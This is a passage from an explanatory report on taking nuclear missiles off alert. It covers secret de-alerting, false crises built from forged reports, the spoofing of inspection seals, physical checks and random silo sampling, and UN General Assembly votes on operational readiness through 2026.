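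The result depends on how a country spreads its warheads across its missiles. If it put ten on each missile, 500 warheads would occupy 50 silos, and a rival with 500 warheads could aim two at each silo using only 100 of them. The rival would need 1,000 warheads if each missile carried one, because there would be 500 silos to hit. These numbers are illustrative, and Podvig's calculations used more realistic forces. Podvig acknowledged that Russia could protect itself by using single-warhead missiles or sending more submarines to sea, but the Russian military had already rejected or resisted such changes. Russia still keeps about half its deployed strategic warheads on land, so the objection probably still applies.

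### De-alerting in secret

Podvig (2004), in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, proposes instead taking the whole force off alert without letting the rival see it. A country that does this protects itself from its own mistakes, because its missiles cannot launch on a false warning whether or not anyone has inspected them. His example is a submarine that is out of range, which cannot take part in a launch on warning even if the rival does not know where it is. The country could announce that it keeps its submarines out of range, as long as it did not say where they were. Science for Peace similarly argues that a political refusal to launch on warning works without verification.

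Secrecy should also prevent a visible race to put forces back on alert. The country would move its forces on and off alert regularly, so returning them to alert would send no alarming signal. A rival could not tell when they were unready, so it would have to assume they were always ready and could not choose a safe moment to attack. Bombers are already off alert, and Podvig argued that submarines on patrol were too, for most purposes, which would leave missiles in silos as the main problem. Podvig did not say how to disable these missiles without anyone noticing, and thought that designing a method might require secret knowledge of the command system.

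The drawback of de-alerting in secret is that it doesn't reassure the rival. A rival that assumes the other side is fully alert has a strong reason to keep its own missiles ready, and it could still launch them by mistake. Suppose each country's posture accounts for half the yearly risk of a mistaken war. If one de-alerts in secret, half the risk remains. Both could remove their halves, but neither would know that the other had done so, and neither could use the change to negotiate deeper cuts. Even so, Barrett and colleagues estimated that the risk would fall by nearly half if both countries lowered their alert half the time, assuming that neither could reliably tell when the other had done so.

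Keeping the secret would be difficult because maintenance teams would have to visit hundreds of silos, and many officers would know what they had done. A spy who learned that the whole force was off alert for months would have found the opening that Bailey and Barish feared. Frequent changes would soon make stolen information out of date, but they would also mean more work at the silos and more activity for satellites to see.

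Secrecy about alert status can protect against one kind of deception. A government that already assumes its rival is fully alert learns nothing new from a forged report that the rival has just restored its missiles to alert. A forged report that the rival was unready would be more dangerous, because it might tempt a government that wanted to strike first. Submarines at sea are the best protection against that temptation.

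### A false crisis that lasts for weeks

Someone who wanted to trick leaders into starting a war with de-alerted missiles would have to deceive them twice, first into putting the missiles back on alert and then into believing they were under attack. The first deception would require false reports that stayed consistent with one another for days or weeks. These reports might include false messages about a mobilisation, altered pictures of missile bases and invented statements by foreign leaders.

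Suppose leaders initially put the chance that a rival is preparing to attack at 1 in 1,000. Over three weeks, six reports arrive from different agencies, each three times as likely to appear if the rival is preparing an attack as if it is not. If the six reports are independent, the chance rises to about 42 per cent, and returning the missiles to alert may seem sensible. If all six come from one source, they count as a single report, and the chance is only about 0.3 per cent. Tracing reports to their origins is tedious, but a government that has weeks can do it.

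A longer delay also makes the deception more likely to be exposed. If investigators had a 10 per cent chance of exposing it each day, it would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving one day but only a 23 per cent chance of surviving two weeks. A measure that takes weeks to reverse therefore protects much better than one that takes hours, as long as leaders keep checking while the crews work, which they may not do. Once warheads are moving, the rival may notice and put its own forces back on alert, turning the false crisis into a real one. Evidence of the forgery might then arrive too late to calm anyone.

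A deceiver could skip the first step and wait for a real crisis. Podvig writes that Soviet planners expected an attack only during a crisis, when they would have time to raise readiness, disperse mobile missiles and submarines, and move leaders to protected command centres. If countries with de-alerted missiles also raised readiness in a crisis today, their missiles would be ready just when officers were most inclined to believe a warning, and a few minutes of false data could again be enough to trigger a launch. If a country had also decided not to launch on warning, that rule would still protect it as long as its leaders followed it.

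### Forged inspections and the checks that resist them

The system for verifying de-alerting could cause a false alarm. Blair and colleagues suggested electronic seals that would report over an encrypted satellite link if anyone put a removed component back. Someone who had broken into the monitoring centre could make dozens of seals seem broken, and the other country might rush to put its own missiles back on alert.

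Ordinary faults would also produce false reports. If there were 400 seals, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a false report on any day, there would be a false report about every 25 days. A 30-day crisis would probably include at least one.

Forged data could also do the opposite, making the seals appear intact while crews restored the missiles. This would help a government preparing a surprise attack, and encryption would not stop it if the seal itself gave false readings. A country could also receive false reports about its own forces. If its screens showed that hundreds of its de-alerted missiles had developed faults, leaders might hurry to restore the rest before they lost them too.

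The safest barriers are ones that no electronic command can remove. An intruder who controls every screen in a command centre cannot pull a steel pin out of a switch in a silo. Someone has to drive there to remove it, and that person can look at the missile before changing anything. Officers who doubt a status report can also send a team to look at the missile and report back in person or by a separate line. Physical barriers and inspections protect against false data about a country's own missiles, but not against a genuine order from leaders who have been misled.

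Checking a rival's missiles is harder, but inspectors do not need to see all of them. If a country had secretly restored 40 of its 400 missiles, inspectors who visited 20 silos chosen at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. The inspectors should choose the silos themselves, with dice or paper lots, and look at the pins or warheads in person. If someone else controlled a computer that chose the silos, they could send the inspectors only to missiles that were still disabled.

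The heavy work of putting many warheads back on missiles is difficult to fake or hide for long. It would require convoys, open silos and lifting equipment at many sites over several weeks. A government could compare its own satellite images with pictures from allies and private companies, and ask people near the bases what they had seen. A forger would have to keep all these sources consistent. Disconnecting a battery or inserting a pin can be reversed with less work and less activity visible from above, so those measures depend more on inspectors inside the silos.

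A physical check doesn't help if leaders order the missiles back to readiness before the check is finished. They could avoid this by deciding in calm times what evidence they would need before giving that order, and by restoring forces in stages. For example, they could first send more submarines to sea while keeping the silo missiles disabled. The stages would also need to be reversible, because a government that discovered it had been fooled would want to lower its alert again quickly, in a way its rival could see.

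### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly first adopted a resolution on "decreasing the operational readiness of nuclear weapons systems" in December 2007. UN News' *General Assembly seeks to minimize threat posed by nuclear weapons* (2007) reports that the Assembly recognised that high readiness increased the risk of unintentional or accidental use. Chile, New Zealand, Nigeria, Sweden and Switzerland sponsored an early version. The Jerusalem Post's *UN c'tee* reports that the three Western nuclear powers voted against it in committee, China abstained, and Russia did not vote. John Duncan, the British ambassador for disarmament, said that "a lot of de-alerting has been done" and that the number of weapons mattered more than their readiness.

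Support later became very broad. The UN General Assembly's *Decreasing the operational readiness of nuclear weapons systems* (2014) passed by 166 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The Assembly's 2018 resolution under the same title lists six predecessors, roughly one every two years. But Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and most countries that voted for the 2014 resolution have no missiles to take off alert.

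The subject has since become less prominent. Reaching Critical Will, a group that tracks disarmament work at the UN, lists no separate resolution on readiness in its *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* or in its list for 2025. The closest substitute is "Reducing nuclear danger", which calls for de-alerting as part of a wider review of nuclear doctrines. It passed by 124 votes to 50 in 2024 and by 117 to 50 in 2025, with 11 abstentions each time. The 50 votes against do not necessarily mean that opposition to de-alerting has grown since 2014, because this is a different and broader text.

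In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems. It "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of those systems until nuclear weapons are gone, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The paragraph containing that demand does not address how quickly missiles can launch.

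On 3 December 2026 the Assembly adopted Japan's general resolution on nuclear disarmament by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). But in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) finds that countries remain divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear technology after that year's review conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Blair and colleagues had planned to verify their stand-down through START I inspections. START I expired long ago, and nothing has replaced New START since it expired, so the United States and Russia would have to build a new inspection system before they could verify a stand-down today. They could still lower their own alert levels first, as Bush and Gorbachev did.
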